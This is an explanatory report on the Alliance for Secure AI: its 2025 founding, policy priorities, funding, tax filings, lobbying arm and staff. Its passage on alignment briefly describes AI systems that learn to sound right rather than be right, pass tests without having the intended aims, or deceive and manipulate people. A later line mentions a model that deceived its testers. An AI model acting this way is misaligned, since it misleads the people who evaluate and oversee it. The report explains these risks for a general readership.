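# The Alliance for Secure AI: its founding in 2025 and its first year

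## What is the Alliance for Secure AI, and what did it say it was for?

The Alliance for Secure AI is a nonprofit organization in Washington, D.C., that campaigns to make the American public, journalists and lawmakers aware of the risks of advanced AI, its term for the most capable AI systems and their likely successors. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican campaign strategist from Texas, founded it and is its chief executive. The corporation's first tax period began in August 2024, but the group launched publicly in the first week of June 2025. In a post on X on 6 June, reproduced by the Washington Examiner (2025), the Alliance introduced itself as "America's newest AI safety group" and said its mission was to see that AI "advances in a way that is safe and secure for humanity". It has no connection with the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body launched in July 2024 with Google, Microsoft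 and Nvidia among its sponsors (Campus Technology, *Tech Giants Form Open Source AI Security Group*, 2024), or with the Open Secure AI Alliance of July 2026 (NVIDIA, *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*).

### Washington in the spring of 2025

When the Alliance launched, Congress was arguing over whether states could regulate AI. In May the House of Representatives had passed President Trump's budget bill with a clause that would bar states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Republicans hoped to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), which also found that leaders of Trump's populist MAGA movement were trying to promote AI without alienating their blue-collar base. Opposition to the clause grew only after the House vote. The opponents included left-wing Democratic senators, union leaders, religious conservatives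 and populists such as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, according to the journalist Nicky Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Several groups were already pressing Washington for AI safeguards. Woolf interviewed staff at two of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the AI Policy Network, which he describes as bipartisan. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which describes itself as nonpartisan, brings lawmakers together with business leaders, engineers and national security experts. VentureBeat reported that in March 2024 Steinhauser and Mark Beall launched a bipartisan AI safety super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), with plans for a national voter education campaign on AI policy. Beall later became the AI Policy Network's head of government affairs.

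Neither the worry about AI nor the appeal to both parties was new, but Steinhauser said he saw a gap among ordinary voters. *Shifting the Narrative*, an undated and plainly promotional article in International Business Times, is useful for his statements. In it, he complained that "very few people are asking what we might be giving up along the way". He wanted to build ties with conservatives, liberal activists and families, and with a Congress that "needs to hear from their constituents, not just from Big Tech lobbyists".

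Steinhauser made a more pointed argument to conservatives in *Why Conservatives Must Lead on Securing AI* (2025), published in Townhall on 21 June. He said they had a duty to act because they held power in Washington and many governorships. He also argued that they had their own reasons to distrust the industry, describing Silicon Valley's largest companies as left-leaning and accusing them of censorship and of collusion with the Biden administration. He warned that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most mental work, might let those companies and the government build a surveillance state together. He also warned that China, terrorists or other enemies might use advanced AI to design a bioweapon or disable power and water systems.

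The column is weak evidence of a gap on the right, because Steinhauser also listed conservatives who had already taken up the cause, among them Senator Josh Hawley, Governor Ron DeSantis, Bannon and Tucker Carlson. He has a stronger case that someone needed to explain AI risk in terms conservatives would recognize. Bannon's listeners shared little vocabulary with readers of technical papers on the subject, and Steinhauser came from the same world as those listeners. In the autumn he told Woolf that the central issue for the religious right was "man's place in the cosmos", the belief that God made human beings in his image and that nothing should supersede them.

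Some of the group's first press coverage presented a general problem, that companies deploy AI systems whose biases they have not removed, as a grievance conservative readers already had. In a Washington Examiner article about a study of AI tools that screen job applications, Jason Hausenloy, a safety researcher associated with the Alliance, said the tools favored black and female applicants over white men with identical résumés. He called this, "in some sense", classic DEI, referring to diversity, equity and inclusion programs.

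### The mission, and the two technical problems

In its first months the Alliance described its work as education. Steinhauser signed the June column in Townhall as head of a group "focused on educating policymakers and the public" about what advanced AI would do to society. The International Business Times article adds journalists to that audience, which fits a group that worked largely through opinion columns, interviews and advertisements. According to the same article, the Alliance wanted companies to do more on two technical problems, alignment (whether people can control AI systems) and mechanistic interpretability (whether people can understand them).

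Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train a modern system rather than writing its goals into it line by line. The system is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, and developers repeatedly change those values until the outputs score well on some measure. The score is only a proxy for what the developers want. If human raters reward answers that sound right, for example, the network may learn to sound right rather than be right. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of the problem, says that such systems can show goal-directed behavior while their developers struggle to understand or control what the systems are "trying" to do. A powerful system that tried to deceive or manipulate people could cause harm, so the center aims to find ways to train systems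 to be helpful and honest.

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from the numbers inside a trained network, what computation produces a given behavior. A researcher might find a part of the network that becomes active whenever a certain idea comes up, alter it, and check whether the output changes as predicted. This matters for alignment because a model that has the aims its developers wanted and one that has learned only what passes tests can give the same answers when tested. Evidence from inside the network might tell them apart. Steinhauser put the concern more briefly in public, saying that developers had better be sure they can keep a system more intelligent than people in line with human values, and that "right now, we don't know that we can".

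When the Alliance turned to policy, it used the ideas of alignment and interpretability loosely. Its first long policy statement was *Demand Transparency and Accountability in AI Now*, an open letter to Trump, Vice President Vance and leaders in Congress that it posted for signature in July 2025. The letter asked for AI systems "aligned with our values as a country", which is a political standard, different from whether a system does what its developers meant. It also said companies' lack of transparency contributed to the "black box" around AI. But a company could publish everything it knows about a model and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular answer. A lay reader would not learn from the letter that disclosure rules address what companies keep from the public, while interpretability research addresses what the companies themselves don't understand.

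The Alliance did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Steinhauser argued that "innovation and security must go hand in hand". In a second column, *AI Is the Issue of Our Time* (Townhall, 2025), he wrote that AI "can be a force for good" and objected only to "completely unchecked AI development". In its July letter, the Alliance went slightly further, though it still did not make slower development a goal. It wrote that companies should show that they are limiting the dangers of their systems, even where doing so slowed their work or cut into their profits.

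That position hardened later. In May 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, Steinhauser and Bannon were among more than 60 Trump allies who urged the president in a letter to test and approve the most powerful models before release, which would let the government hold a model back. In November 2026, Politico reported, the Alliance and other nonprofits sued Anthropic and several other AI companies to freeze new models. A freeze on new frontier models would not halt all innovation, but it differs sharply from what the Alliance's assurances in 2025 suggested.

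### From education to policy

By early 2026 the Alliance had a formal policy program, set out under four headings in *Our Priorities* (copy saved on 24 February 2026). Most of the material under those headings dates back to the July letter, so the letter is a better baseline than the launch slogan for judging what was new.

| Priority | July 2025 letter | February 2026 page |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and evaluation | Voluntary standards, with oversight by a well-funded federal center; public money for safety testing and alignment research | Baseline standards for testing advanced models before and after deployment; human control over consequential decisions |
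| Accountability and liability | Company pledges to accept audits and report incidents; protection for whistleblowers | Clearer product liability for foreseeable harms; guardrails for chatbots that deal with vulnerable users; no legal personhood for AI |
| Societal and environmental impact | Possible duty on the largest companies to report which jobs they automate; a rethink of benefits tied to employment | Openness about effects on jobs; investment in workforce transitions; attention to the energy and resources that data centers use |
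| National security | Export controls on advanced chips, with licensing and location checks; money for data center security | Limits on adversaries' access to chips; fewer loopholes; protection of supply chains from theft |

Liability is the largest addition to the February page. A company that caused harm might now face a lawsuit, whereas under the July scheme it would have faced an audit or an incident report. The environmental material is also new. It has little to do with the dangers to humanity that the Alliance talked about at its launch, but it gives the group something to say to people who live near a data center and have no opinion about artificial general intelligence. The February page omits whistleblower protection, which was prominent in July, and doesn't mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that much of the July letter depended on.

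On testing, the Alliance had come to trust the companies less. In July it had called voluntary standard-setting by the laboratories "the best path forward", provided the federal center oversaw it. In late August, according to Woolf, a group of technology companies and investors pledged $200 million to two super PACs that would oppose AI-skeptic politicians. Peyton Hornberger, who runs the Alliance's communications, told Woolf that the companies did not seem open to compromise. In his September column in Townhall, Steinhauser wrote of "Big Tech's war against dissenting opinions" and declared the Alliance a partner of Encode and The Midas Project, two watchdog groups that had received subpoenas from OpenAI. The pledge probably explains some of the change in tone, although Steinhauser had written harshly about the same companies in June.

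The Alliance moved from education to advocacy less sharply than its own descriptions suggest. It opposed the ban on state AI laws in its first month. On 30 June, when it began a six-figure advertising campaign, The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) already described it as an advocacy group that wanted to push for regulation. The July letter, which requested export controls and federal funding, came within eight weeks of the launch. Over the following months, the group did this work more openly and systematically. In October 2025 a separate organization, Alliance for Secure AI Action, registered to lobby Congress, while still describing itself as a nonprofit that "educates the public about the implications of advanced AI". Around December the Alliance for Secure AI started a weekly newsletter for policymakers and their staff. On the February page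 it defined its focus as "organizing support for bipartisan policy solutions", and the Alliance for Secure AI's *Meet the Team*, a staff page archived in March 2026, lists building support for "enforceable safeguards" as the policy director's job.

The bills the group lobbied on roughly indicate which priorities it acted on first. The Alliance for Secure AI Action's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the last quarter of 2025, lists seven measures. At least three concern advanced chips, including the Chip Security Act, which was endorsed in the July letter. One, the GUARD Act, deals with chatbots and children, and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act resembles the July proposal that companies report automated jobs. The list also includes the annual defense bill, which could contain provisions on almost any subject. No title on the list mentions safety testing of advanced models, the first of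 the four priorities and the one closest to the group's founding concern.

The Alliance's emphasis was drifting toward work and wages. Hornberger had sorted public worries for Woolf into "two big buckets", the immediate harms, such as chatbots that exploit children, and the existential and long-term ones. The Alliance for Secure AI's *External Affairs & Coalitions Associate (Labor and Grassroots)* (2026), a job advertisement of 1 July 2026, is almost entirely about workers. The Alliance wanted an organizer to recruit union leaders and run "bottom-up" pressure campaigns aimed at federal and state policymakers, which goes well beyond education in the ordinary sense. It described its purpose as making AI "a tool for empowerment, not displacement". The advertisement does not mention catastrophe, though that may only reflect the post on offer.

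### How others described it

In September 2025, Politico called the Alliance a "bipartisan nonprofit trying to push a middle-ground approach to AI guardrails". Its positions that year fit this description reasonably well. Controls on chip exports to China had sponsors in both parties, and the Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to one. The Alliance's staff also came from both parties. But its messages were often partisan, with a different one for each side. The Hill described two advertisements, one with Bannon and Elon Musk for Fox News and Newsmax, and the other with Senator Bernie Sanders and the podcaster Ezra Klein for MSNBC and CNN.

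"Middle-ground" is the more doubtful half of the label, and it became more doubtful over time. When Axios reported the letter of May 2026, it called Steinhauser a conservative anti-AI activist. It also described the prevailing view in the White House as the opposite of the letter's, favoring light regulation and knocking down most state AI laws. "Anti-AI" fits poorly with what Steinhauser had written about the technology's benefits, but demanding government approval before release was not a middle position in the debate inside the administration.

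The sharpest criticism of groups like the Alliance concerns their funding. In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had produced the public's distrust of the technology. He meant a network of groups funded by billionaires from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to wherever it will do the most good. Fortune (2025) put the alleged plot at $1 billion. *The $43 Billion Machine*, published by the conservative group Bull Moose Project, repeats the charge at greater length and says that the donors' political giving went almost entirely to Democrats. Its summary names the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute but not the Alliance, and no prominent critic appears to have made the accusation against the Alliance by name.

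Steinhauser in effect turned the charge back on such critics. He told a reporter, in an article that the Daily Herald carried, that Trump was under pressure from a "small cabal of tech bros" with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, and that the president's own base did not want what they wanted. Polls can help settle what the base wanted. Whether Sacks's description fits the Alliance depends on who its donors were.

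## How was it set up, in what legal form and with whose money?

The Alliance's first donors are undisclosed. A tax return shows that the group had little money before its launch and lists its officers and directors. Two of them have the same names as staff of Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025), one of the largest funders of AI safety work.

### A corporation older than its name

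The Alliance is the public name of the nonprofit corporation Future Tech Insights Inc. When the Alliance and three other nonprofits sued AI companies in November 2026, the complaint listed the corporation as a plaintiff "doing business as" the Alliance, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The corporation's first tax return, which is available on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings, covers 20 August to 31 December 2024. A corporation's first tax period normally starts on the day it is formed, so Future Tech Insights was probably more than nine months old when it launched the Alliance.

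Steinhauser signed that return as chief executive on 28 April 2025. The web address on it already contained the words "secure AI", but the full name came into use on 3 June, according to the trademark application that the Alliance for Secure AI filed through the corporation on 23 June. The application covers promoting public awareness of AI safety issues and running a website about them. In November the trademark office sent a non-final action, a letter listing problems that an applicant must resolve before the office will approve a mark. The application was still pending in January 2026.

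The tax exemption also came in 2025. Future Tech Insights marked its application as pending on the April return, and Granted's *Future Tech Insights Inc*, an entry in a directory for grant seekers, lists 2025 as the year of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling. If both are right, the ruling came in late April at the earliest and possibly after the launch. A ruling after the launch would have made little practical difference, because an exemption normally applies retroactively from the date of formation if a group applies within 27 months. The Alliance was therefore founded as a public campaign in 2025, but the corporation behind it dates from 2024.

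### What $100,000 paid for

Future Tech Insights filed a Form 990-EZ, the short return for small nonprofits. It reported $100,000 in contributions, $1 of interest and $4,143 of expenses, which left $95,858. The expenses were all fees to independent contractors, and the balance sheet lists the same $4,143 as still owed, so the corporation had paid out no cash by the end of the year. It described its work in 2024 as planning for 2025, setting up operations and starting research on hiring a team. Its five officers and directors, including Steinhauser, were unpaid and each worked an average of one hour a week.

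The public copy omits contributors' details, as the law allows for a charity of this kind. It shows only one contributor entry, which suggests that a single donor gave the whole $100,000, though the redaction may have merged several entries into one.

Future Tech Insights claimed the status of a publicly supported charity, which dependence on one donor would eventually have put at risk. Such a charity generally has to draw at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Most of a very large gift doesn't count toward that third unless it comes from a government body or another publicly supported charity. A new group has its first five years to build a wider base of support, so Future Tech Insights had until the end of 2028.

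It needed more money much sooner than that. The six-figure advertising campaign of June 2025 required at least $100,000, more than the corporation had at the start of the year, and by the summer it also had staff to pay. Somebody must have given or promised much more in the first half of 2025, and the source of that money is also undisclosed.

### The names on the return

The return lists Jason Schukraft as president and treasurer, Molly Kovite as secretary, Page Hedley and Mike Levine as directors, and Steinhauser as chief executive. It doesn't give their other jobs, but people with the same names as the first four all worked in or around the philanthropy that funds AI safety.

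A Jason Schukraft joined Open Philanthropy in April 2022. In July 2025 its staff page *Jason Schukraft* described him as a research fellow who looked for new areas where the funder could have a large effect. The later version, Coefficient Giving's *Jason Schukraft*, adds that he had been a grantmaker on its AI governance team. He now leads its efforts to find other donors for the groups it supports on global catastrophic risks. A Molly Kovite joined in January 2021 and is the funder's general counsel, according to Coefficient Giving's *Molly Kovite*. She already held that post when Open Philanthropy advertised for another lawyer in 2025.

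The other two had looser ties to the same funder. A Mike Levine had joined TSD, a communications firm, in 2022 after leading Open Philanthropy's communications for five years. His early clients at the firm included Open Philanthropy and other organizations broadly aligned with effective altruism, according to TSD's *Mike Levine*. The Org's *Page Hedley*, a directory profile and the best source on Hedley's 2024, lists a job as AI program director at Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors, from April 2024 to April 2025, and an earlier one as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI. By May 2025 Hedley was a senior adviser at the Forecasting Research Institute and had co-written an open letter urging state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring, according to the podcast *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and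 colleagues, 2025).

These are only matches of names, and none of the biographies mentions Future Tech Insights. But two matches of uncommon surnames at one employer would be an odd coincidence, and the corporation's address makes coincidence less likely. Its IRS return gave an address on Howard Street in San Francisco that matches, down to the unit number, the mailing address on Open Philanthropy's *Contact Us* page in April 2024. Open Philanthropy was still using that address in May 2025. By June the corporation had given the trademark office an address in Washington.

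Open Philanthropy staff most likely helped to set up the corporation and ran it on paper until the Alliance had its own office. Their involvement would not establish who gave the $100,000, because foundation employees sometimes sit on the boards of groups their employer has no connection to, as well as groups it funds.

No published grant to the Alliance or to Future Tech Insights has surfaced that would settle the question. The AI grants that Open Philanthropy had listed by June 2025 include $59,400 for a university laboratory's work, $100,000 for a training camp at Berkeley and $1,557,000 for the running costs of a research group called Timaeus, so a grant of the size shown on the return would not have been unusual. The lack of a listed grant doesn't rule out the funder's involvement, because it also advises wealthy people who give in their own names. Writing about policy work, Coefficient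 Giving said that right-of-center groups benefit from having "identifiably right-of-center funders", and that in this field it typically advises other donors on their own giving. A group meant to win over conservatives might plausibly look for money elsewhere for that reason, but it is not known whether the Alliance did.

The return also makes it less clear that Steinhauser was the founder, as he is usually described. The idea may have been his, since he was already campaigning on AI safety in March 2024, five months before the corporation's first tax period began. Filers must list everyone who held office during the tax year, so he was probably chief executive before the end of 2024. But the corporation had a separate president, and in most nonprofits the board appoints the chief executive. Steinhauser may have had the plan and sought experienced people to help him carry it out, or people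 close to Open Philanthropy may have wanted such a group and recruited him to lead it. The return is consistent with both accounts. "Founding chief executive" is the safer title, although "founder" is fair enough for the public campaign, which he led from its first day.

### The argument over the money

These details bear on Sacks's charge that a few rich donors had manufactured the public's distrust of AI. Bull Moose Project puts Coefficient Giving and its main backer, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, at the center of this donor network. By the group's count, Moskovitz has made $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. The group describes organizations that receive the network's money as fronts that "launder donor intent". The critics do not mention the Alliance, but its first tax return shows closer ties to Coefficient Giving than their silence would suggest.

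The figures in the accusation are weaker evidence than they appear. Donors have spent $5.9 billion of the roughly $43 billion in the Bull Moose Project's headline figure and have only pledged the rest. The $3.9 billion in grants that it attributes to Coefficient Giving equals the total that Open Philanthropy reported in 2025 for all the grants it had recommended since its formation. That total includes grants for global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, so it doesn't measure spending on AI policy.

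The Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial ties with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which Trump's former chief of staff oversees, according to *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary that calls one newspaper's account of the report deceptive. A shared address is also the best evidence connecting Future Tech Insights to Open Philanthropy. In both cases, it shows that the two organizations are close, but not that one directs the other.

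No evidence has appeared that donors chose the Alliance's positions, so critics have not shown that it was a front. The partisan part of the charge also fits poorly, since a Republican strategist ran the group and worked alongside Bannon. Still, conservative readers of Steinhauser's columns had good reason to care who was behind the group. He was telling them to distrust Silicon Valley's money and its ties to Democrats, and staff of a funder built on a Facebook fortune had apparently helped set up his organization.

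Steinhauser does not appear to have said publicly who paid for the Alliance. His replies have instead dealt with the critics' motives. In October 2025, during a dispute over OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits, he said OpenAI seemed convinced that its critics were part of something organized, according to TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. OpenAI had not subpoenaed the Alliance. His remark about a "cabal of tech bros" also concerned motives.

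### Why it added a lobbying arm

Future Tech Insights has 501(c)(3) tax status, which is for charitable and educational groups. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and private foundations can make grants to it with little paperwork. In return, it must stay out of elections and keep its lobbying within limits.

Lobbying here means only attempts to influence specific legislation, either by taking a position on a bill with lawmakers or their staff, or by urging the public to contact them about it. An advertisement that warns about advanced AI in general terms counts as education, as does a balanced study of a bill, even if it reaches a conclusion. Lawsuits are not lobbying either, which is why the corporation could itself be a plaintiff in November 2026.

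By default, a 501(c)(3) must not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a phrase the law leaves vague. A charity can instead choose a limit based on its spending. It may then spend on lobbying up to 20 percent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable work in a year, 15 percent of the next $500,000, and smaller shares above that, with lobbying capped at $1 million a year. A group that spends $1 million on its charitable work could therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying. No more than a quarter of that, $43,750, could go to asking the public to press lawmakers, which is the sort of work a campaigning group most wants to do.

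The Alliance probably began using its lobbying allowance early. Its July 2025 letter to congressional leaders endorsed the Chip Security Act, which counts as lobbying under tax law and is legal for a charity in limited amounts. A group that expects to lobby a lot usually sets up a second organization under section 501(c)(4), the status for social welfare groups. A 501(c)(4) can lobby without limit in support of its purpose, and it can back candidates as long as electoral politics isn't its main activity. Its donors get no charitable deduction, so most groups keep the charity for research and public education and raise separate money for the 501(c)(4). The two can share staff and offices if each pays its share of the costs. Neither has to name its donors publicly.

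Alliance for Secure AI Action looks like an organization of that second kind. Its federal lobbying registration took effect on 27 October 2025, less than five months after the launch. An organization that employs its own lobbyists generally has to register once it spends, or expects to spend, more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, so the registration suggests more than occasional lobbying. The group also registered in Virginia on 11 December, about a month before the state legislature began its 2026 session. VPAP's *The Alliance for Secure AI Action*, a page from a nonprofit that tracks money in Virginia politics, lists Steinhauser as the group's principal contact and Riki Parikh as its lobbyist. Parikh's title there is policy director, the same as at the Alliance. The only subject on the Virginia registration is artificial intelligence.

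Its tax status is unconfirmed, since neither registration lists one and no IRS record of the organization has surfaced. The most likely status is 501(c)(4), because the usual reason to create a separate body is to avoid the limits on lobbying. Its budget is also unknown, as is how much of it came from the Alliance. A 501(c)(3) may give money to such an affiliate, but anything the affiliate then spends on lobbying counts against the charity's own limit unless the charity restricts the grant to other uses.

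### The missing second return

No tax return for 2025 has surfaced, so the Alliance's income, spending, salaries and board in its first public year remain unknown. The group is not necessarily late. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year had to file by 15 May 2026 but could extend the deadline to mid-November just by asking, and the IRS may then take months to release the return.

The next return should be much more informative than the first. Only groups with less than $200,000 in receipts and less than $500,000 in assets may use the short form, and a staffed organization running national advertisements almost certainly no longer qualifies. The full Form 990 would show what Steinhauser earned, how much the charity spent on lobbying, whether it paid money to Alliance for Secure AI Action, and whether Schukraft and Kovite were still in office, but not the donors' names. In the meantime, anyone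 can ask the Alliance for its recent returns and its application for exemption, which federal law requires a 501(c)(3) to provide on request. A new group has to describe its plans and project its budget in that application.

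## Who were its first staff and advisers?

The directors on the 2024 tax return each gave the corporation about an hour a week, so other people must have built the campaign. Steinhauser led them, and he is the only one who was certainly working there when the Alliance launched. By March 2026 he had a staff of nine. Most had come from political campaigns or congressional offices, split roughly evenly between the right and the left, and none listed experience building or studying AI systems. The Alliance does not appear to have named any advisers.

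### Steinhauser's career before AI

Steinhauser made his name in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that rose in 2009 against government spending and President Obama's policies. From 2009 to 2012 he directed federal and state campaigns at FreedomWorks, a conservative and libertarian group that trained volunteers, according to The Verge's *Both sides of the aisle hate the AI moratorium* (2025). The job took him to more than 40 states. He was lead organizer of the Taxpayer March on Washington on 12 September 2009, which the Alliance for Secure AI calls the largest protest by limited-government activists in American history.

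He then moved into election campaigns. In 2012 he and his wife, Randan, founded Steinhauser Strategies, a public relations and political consulting firm. The next year Senator John Cornyn of Texas, then the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, hired Steinhauser to run his 2014 re-election campaign. Many Tea Party activists distrusted party leaders like Cornyn, who presumably wanted a manager they trusted. Steinhauser also managed winning campaigns for two Texas congressmen, Michael McCaul and Dan Crenshaw.

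His comments on AI reflect both parts of that career. He told The Verge that Republicans in Congress would keep following the industry's money until they saw "more and more regular people engaging in this" by calling their offices, going to town hall meetings and speaking out online, which is how the Tea Party applied pressure. He also argued, as a consultant would, that voters would blame the party in power if AI contributed to a bad economy, so Republicans should plan for where opinion would be in six to nine months.

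His career also gave him access to people on the other side. He said he had talked many times with Senator Ted Cruz, who backed a moratorium on state AI laws, and had asked him whether the United States could agree with China not to race toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Cruz did not believe such a deal was possible. Steinhauser also said he knew and liked Joe Lonsdale, one of the technology investors he thought had "disproportionate influence" on Cruz's side. Their talks had not changed Cruz's mind, which may help to explain why Steinhauser put so much faith in constituents' phone calls.

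Steinhauser had spent years campaigning for smaller government, but he was now asking for new rules. He told The Verge that he shared Cruz's dislike of burdensome regulation but thought advanced AI was "a different category", partly because "we could easily lose control of it". His position on the moratorium was largely consistent with both views, since conservatives have long defended the powers of the states. He compared the states' resistance on AI with Republicans' fight against Obama over health care 15 years earlier. The letter he signed in May 2026 was harder to reconcile with his past, because it asked the federal government to approve new models. States' rights can't justify that request, so it rests entirely on his claim that AI is exceptionally dangerous.

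### How he came to AI

Steinhauser does not seem to have published his reasons for taking up AI risk. The earliest dated evidence of his interest is the super PAC that he and Mark Beall launched in March 2024. Both men are alumni of the Institute of World Politics, a graduate school in Washington that advertised a joint talk by them on AI, national security and global stability. Steinhauser earned a master's degree there in statecraft and international affairs. In 2020 he joined the Texas State Guard, where he became a company commander and earned a badge in emergency management. That training would make it natural to think about the disasters he described in his first column for Townhall.

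He also sits on the board of the AI Policy Institute, which polls American voters about AI and promotes policies to deal with its risks. The institute's *Our Mission* page, as saved in March 2026, gave its purpose as finding political solutions to potential catastrophic risks, and argued that politicians need to see voter support before they will act. Steinhauser's approach is very similar. The institute's head, Daniel Colson, also founded and runs the AI Policy Network, the lobbying group where Beall went to work.

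The evidence for the board seat comes from the Alliance's staff page, which gives no starting date. The AI Policy Institute named only Colson under "Our Team" in both March 2026 and December. Small nonprofits often leave their boards off their websites, so the omission is no reason to doubt that Steinhauser has the seat. But without a starting date, it is unclear whether the institute drew him into the field or recruited him after he had entered it.

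He didn't dispute it when an interviewer for The Verge said he had begun work on the Alliance in 2024. He said that for most of that year the public had little idea how fast AI was moving, and that awareness began to rise late in the year. He gave much of the credit to journalists such as Kevin Roose and Ezra Klein, and also to the "DeepSeek moment" of January 2025, when a Chinese company released a model that rivaled leading American ones at a much lower reported cost.

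The same article calls Steinhauser a cofounder but doesn't name any others. This is only slight evidence that he started the group with others, because the article also misdates the launch, placing it in July instead of June.

He seems more worried about AI itself than about the industry around it. In an interview about data centers with The Fayette County Record, the newspaper of his home county in Texas, he shared his neighbors' concerns about energy, water and the changing countryside, but said he was even more concerned about what AI was doing to human beings.

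### Who was there at the start

The fullest list of staff is the Alliance's own page, archived in March 2026, nine months after the launch. It doesn't give hiring dates, so the last column of the table gives the earliest date each person is known to have been at the Alliance. Some may have joined much earlier.

| Person | Role in March 2026 | Earlier political work | At the Alliance by |
|---|---|---|---|
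| Brendan Steinhauser | Chief executive | FreedomWorks; Republican campaigns in Texas | 2024 |
| Josiah Gaiter | Operations director | Grassroots advocacy and campaigns, party not stated | March 2026 |
| Peyton Hornberger | Communications director | Young Americans for Liberty (libertarian) | July 2025 |
| Stephanie Justice | Press secretary | Democratic National Committee; Nevada Democrats and unions | March 2026 |
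| Lilly Rozansky | Press assistant | Democratic members of Congress and campaigns | March 2026 |
| Anang Mittal | Managing director, creative | Republican leaders in the House and Senate | December 2025 (probable) |
| Cameron Glass | Creative assistant | None listed | March 2026 |
| Dylan Oliver | Social media manager | Young Americans for Liberty (libertarian) | March 2026 |
| Riki Parikh | Policy director | Democratic senators; Department of Homeland Security | December 2025 |
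| Caleb Knapp | Senior policy manager | Kamala Harris's presidential campaign; a Democratic congresswoman | March 2026 |

Hornberger is the staff member most likely to have been there near the beginning. She published a column in USA Today on 25 July 2025, seven weeks after the launch, and by the autumn she was running a communications team, according to Woolf, so at least one of her colleagues had probably joined by then. Parikh's date comes from the lobbying registration in Virginia. Mittal's is inferred from a December report in The Verge that the Alliance employed someone from the office of Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Mittal, a former head of digital for the Speaker, is the only person on the March list who fits.

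For a few of the others, previous jobs suggest the earliest they could have joined. Justice worked for the Democratic National Committee during the 2024 election and Knapp for the Harris campaign, so neither is likely to have joined before November 2024. Rozansky worked on Susan Crawford's campaign for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which ended in April 2025, so she is very unlikely to have started more than about two months before the launch and may have started long after it.

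The list may also leave out people who had already left. According to The Verge, a staff member in December had worked for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the party's campaign arm for House elections. Nobody on the March page lists a job there. The staff member may have left over the winter, or the reporter may have confused the committee with the Democratic National Committee, where Justice had worked. Jason Hausenloy, the safety researcher whom the Washington Examiner linked to the Alliance in its first month, is also missing from the page, although he may never have been an employee.

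### How bipartisan was the staff?

The Alliance's claim to be bipartisan holds up well. Four of the ten had worked for Democrats, and four had come from the right, two through Republican politics and two through Young Americans for Liberty, a youth group that campaigns for limited government. Gaiter's and Glass's biographies don't indicate a party. Both groups included people who had held significant jobs in national politics. Mittal had been creative director for Mitch McConnell when he led the Senate, and Parikh had been counsel to Senator Michael Bennet, press secretary to Senator Mark Warner and senior counselor to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Tina Nguyen, who interviewed Steinhauser for The Verge, wrote that she was shocked to find such a mixture in one political organization in 2025.

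People from the right led the organization, its communications and its creative work, while Democrats held both policy posts and the two press jobs under Hornberger. This arrangement probably helped in Virginia, since Warner represents the state and Democrats controlled its legislature. It was more awkward in Congress, because Republicans had the majority in both chambers and neither policy specialist listed any work for a Republican. Steinhauser presumably had to handle many of the conversations with Republicans in Congress himself.

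The conservative half of the staff came from the part of the right that distrusted concentrated power, where FreedomWorks and Young Americans for Liberty recruited. This helps explain why the Alliance talked to conservatives so much about surveillance. Hornberger's column in USA Today was about Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts. Conservatives loyal mainly to business would have found less to agree with in the Alliance's message, and nobody on the staff had an obvious background in that wing of the party.

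### Mostly communicators

The staff's professions were much less varied. Six of the ten worked in communications, three on press and messaging and three on video, design and social media. Only two worked on policy, and both had also done a good deal of communications work. Parikh had been a press secretary and had held public affairs and policy communications jobs at Meta and LinkedIn. Knapp had advised clients on legislative strategy and crisis communications at FGS Global, a consulting firm, and had then been a communications fellow for Representative Joyce Beatty.

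Its staff's experience suited the Alliance well for its first task, reaching people who did not follow AI. Mittal had run the creative department at Targeted Victory, a Republican digital firm, and Hornberger and Oliver had marketed a national political movement to students. Justice had handled communications for the Nevada AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation. That experience became more useful as the Alliance turned toward jobs and wages.

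Several of the staff had held jobs related to technology but had not developed it. Mittal had been on YouTube's civics team during the 2020 election, and Parikh had advised on emerging technology at Homeland Security. Glass had produced videos for policy institutes on subjects that included AI governance. The Alliance calls Hornberger an expert on AI policy, but *Peyton Hornberger*, a speaker biography from George Mason University's Center for Assurance Research and Engineering, lists five years of political organizing and communications. She seems to have gained her expertise in AI policy mainly through her work at the Alliance.

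The Alliance had no technical employee. As a campaign, it did not need to run its own experiments, and it could rely on published research or ask specialists for help. But when a laboratory reported that a model had deceived its testers, nobody on the staff was trained to judge how much the experiment showed before the result went into an advertisement or a briefing. A researcher might also have caught the July 2025 letter's confusion of disclosure with interpretability. Hausenloy may have provided some of this expertise early on, but what he did for the Alliance, and for how long, is unknown.

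## What did it do between June 2025 and June 2026?

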